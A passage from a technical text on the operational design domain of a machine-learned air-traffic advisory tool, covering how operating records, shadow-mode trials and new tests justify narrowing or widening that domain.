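Operating records show where the written ODD is wrong, provided they cover more than accidents. For each recommendation, the service needs to record the conditions, any warning, what the controller did and how the traffic developed. When the tool recommends a bad turn and the controller rejects it, the tool has still failed, but the failure does not appear in the separation figures.

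If such failures cluster in one part of the ODD, the developer can narrow the ODD immediately, because doing so only withdraws a claim. Suppose most of the bad advice occurs when there are 13 to 15 aircraft, and the developer lowers the limit to 12. If 10% of situations now fall outside the ODD, 84% of the warnings from the monitor described earlier will be correct, compared with a third before. But controllers will have to manage without supported advice ten times as often, and the service has to check that they can.

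Widening the ODD is harder to justify from records, because a tool that withholds advice outside its ODD leaves no evidence of how good that advice would be. The developer can run the learned component with its output hidden and compare its recommendations with what controllers did. If 300 independent cases with 16 to 18 aircraft contain no bad recommendation, the failure rate in that traffic is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Judging the recommendations requires a simulator or an expert, because no aircraft followed them.

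Each widening also calls for new tests, for several reasons:

- The old tests do not cover the new region. If the parameter space has 15 traffic counts, 20 bins of closing speed and 10 of distance, raising the limit from 15 to 18 adds 600 cells to the original 3,000, and no earlier test inside the ODD has entered any of them.
- The boundary has moved. Warnings that worked at the 16th aircraft now have to work at the 19th.
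- The developer may have retrained the component on busier traffic, which can change its advice in the old region too.
- Controllers may respond more slowly with 18 aircraft. The relation between closing speed and distance then excludes more pairs, so a wider limit on one parameter can force a narrower one elsewhere.

Torens and Gupta want to close this loop in simulation by using the results of monitored runs to refine the ODD, then generating new scenarios from the refined version. The loop would also need live records to supply conditions that the simulation leaves out. A service could begin with the warnings that controllers dismissed. If the tool's advice was sound in most of those cases, the limit may be too tight; otherwise, controllers have stopped trusting a monitor that was right.
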